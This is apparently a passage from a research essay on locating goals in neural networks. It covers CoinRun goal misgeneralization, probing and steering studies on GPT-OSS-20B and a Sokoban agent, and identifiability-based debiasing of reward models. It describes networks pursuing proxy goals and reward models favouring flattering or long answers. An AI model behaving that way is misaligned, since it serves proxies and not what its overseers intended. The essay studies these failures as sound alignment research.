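The CoinRun system has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and that its estimate peaked just before the end wall. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it ran through all 114 times it got there.

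The actor's proxy therefore seems to be "move right", while the critic's is closer to "reach the wall". A variable that encodes the critic's estimate might look like the system's goal, but it wouldn't predict what the system does when moving right and reaching the wall require different actions. The result also shows how a list of candidate goals can be incomplete, since "reach the end of the level" seemed like one goal until a new test separated it into two.

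Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025). They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of probe did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because very different internal states can realize the same goal.

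The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Sorting points into two clusters doesn't involve pursuing an outcome, so these networks may not have had goals to find. Raw weights can also be a poor input for a probe. If a linear network has a hidden layer, doubling the weights into that layer and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices together would remove this ambiguity and might have made the tasks easy to tell apart.

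Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual argument is stronger. A mouse that heads for cheese may be after that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always describe its goal in more detail. Part of the goal may also lie in the mouse's surroundings. The mouse might only look for something yellow, and find cheese because of where it lives. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a chosen model fits a system, and is not an objective measurement of the system. They accept that such measures can still be useful.

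Identifiability theory suggests that researchers can determine a goal relative to a stated list of candidates, just as they can determine a latent variable relative to a stated model. For example, testing the mouse with white cheese would show whether it is looking for cheese or for yellow things. The result would be objective, even though it couldn't exclude candidates that nobody has listed.

### What probes and edits measure

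In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goal-related information in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time towards a square marked as the goal. A small non-linear probe found 83% to 99% of the goal squares from the model's activations, depending on grid size. It also wrongly marked neighbouring squares, but on average its best guess was less than two steps from the true goal.

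The prompt had told the model where the goal was and instructed it to go there, so the probe recovers a fact about the grid, which corresponds to a latent. It does not measure how strongly the model is drawn to the goal square. A second probe, applied just before the model answered, predicted the model's next move with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. That result gives information about a plan, but different goals can lead to the same next move.

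The model's behaviour around a useless key gives more evidence about weights. One set of mazes had a key but no door to unlock. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. But the prompt explained that keys open doors, so the model may also have misunderstood the task.

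Mistaken beliefs can also make behaviour misleading. Arghal and colleagues used the probe to reconstruct the grid as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some apparent departures from the goal may therefore come from an inaccurate map, although the model's moves overall fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

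They also tested whether these activations affect behaviour by copying them between runs in which the agent or the goal was in different places, so that the best moves differed. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts across the three layers tested. Copying all layers at once did change it, if they did this at the text of the grid or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't reveal which activations hold the goal.

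Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used much more targeted edits in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. For each square, linear probes could predict the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' direction vectors to the network's activations to steer it onto the long route. The table gives the share of attempts in which the network solved the level by the long route, with the range over the three layers they edited.

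| Edited plan | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's path | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

This is good evidence that the network uses these activations as a plan. But an attempt counted as a success only if the network still solved the puzzle, so in the successful runs the edit changed the route but not the goal.

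An edit to a goal variable should instead change which outcome the network pursues, and the network should then find its own route to that outcome in unfamiliar levels. In CoinRun, for example, raising w₁ should make the player detour to coins wherever they are, without a separate edit for each route. Even that would not prove that no other variable could redirect the network, because explanations of a network's internals are often not unique.

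### Separating the candidates before training

Causal representation learning could help prevent goal misgeneralization by giving a network separate variables for things like coins and walls before it learns to act. If the network also tracked its uncertainty about what people want, it could request demonstrations in situations that separate strongly correlated features. For example, a CoinRun agent could request a demonstration with the coin in the middle of the level.

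No method can separate features that are perfectly correlated in all the available data, although a small amount of new data in which they vary separately may be enough. Learning causal variables is also difficult, as the failures on the light tunnel showed. Applying these methods only to human preferences may be more practical than applying them to everything a network represents. A network that has learned what people want will not necessarily pursue it, because even a good representation of human preferences is only a latent variable, and the network may give it little weight. Simple grid games, where the designers know the true variables, would be a sensible place to test the idea.

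### Reward models with identification guarantees

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. A reward model may learn to favour long or flattering answers if the answers people prefer tend to have these features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses identifiability theory to try to remove such biases.

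The first theorem requires an observed proxy, S, for the unwanted feature, such as answer length. Under the theorem's assumptions, the latents that are independent of S can be recovered as a block, even if S takes only two values. The reward model then uses only that block, so it should not respond to length.

The main assumption is that every event involving the unwanted latents changes in probability when S changes. This can't be true when S has two values and the latents are continuous. Suppose an unwanted latent is normally distributed with variance 1, and with mean 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones. The probability that it lies between 0 and 1 is 34% in both cases. Such an event exists for any two continuous distributions.

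This problem can make the recovery itself fail. If two of the wanted latents are standard normal and independent of each other and of the unwanted latent, the data again allow the two to be rotated by an angle that depends on the unwanted latent. The learned block then contains the unwanted latent, however much S varies.

The definition of "unwanted" can also exclude too much. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, accuracy is not independent of length, so the method would treat accuracy as a bias. This problem affects one of the paper's experiments. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues simulated flattery by adding "Yes, you are right." to some answers. In the training data, the phrase mostly accompanied correct answers, so correctness was not independent of it. The theorem therefore can't explain why a reward model based on the independent latents would still recognize correct answers.

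The method still did better than its rivals. The table gives each reward model's lowest accuracy as the researchers varied how often the misleading feature accompanied the right answer. In the second test, they used shoe reviews. During training, the positive reviews mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size.

| Reward model | Flattery | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 |
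| Earlier debiasing method | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

These gains in robustness are useful, but the scores are not far above chance. In simulations with known latents, the learned and true blocks predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, so recovery was substantial but imperfect.

A second theorem, which does not need S, uses ratings from several people and assumes that each person's ratings are a weighted sum of a subset of the latents. If the ratings vary enough, the data determine the latents that all the raters use, again only as a block. Any bias that all the raters share will therefore count as part of what people want. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also separates the factors behind human preferences from irrelevant ones. It reports that its reward models are more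 accurate on mathematical and dialogue tasks, and that language models trained with them perform better on those tasks.

A language model trained with a perfect reward model might still not learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, the reward was exactly what the designers intended, but the network learned to run to the end of the level rather than to get the coin.
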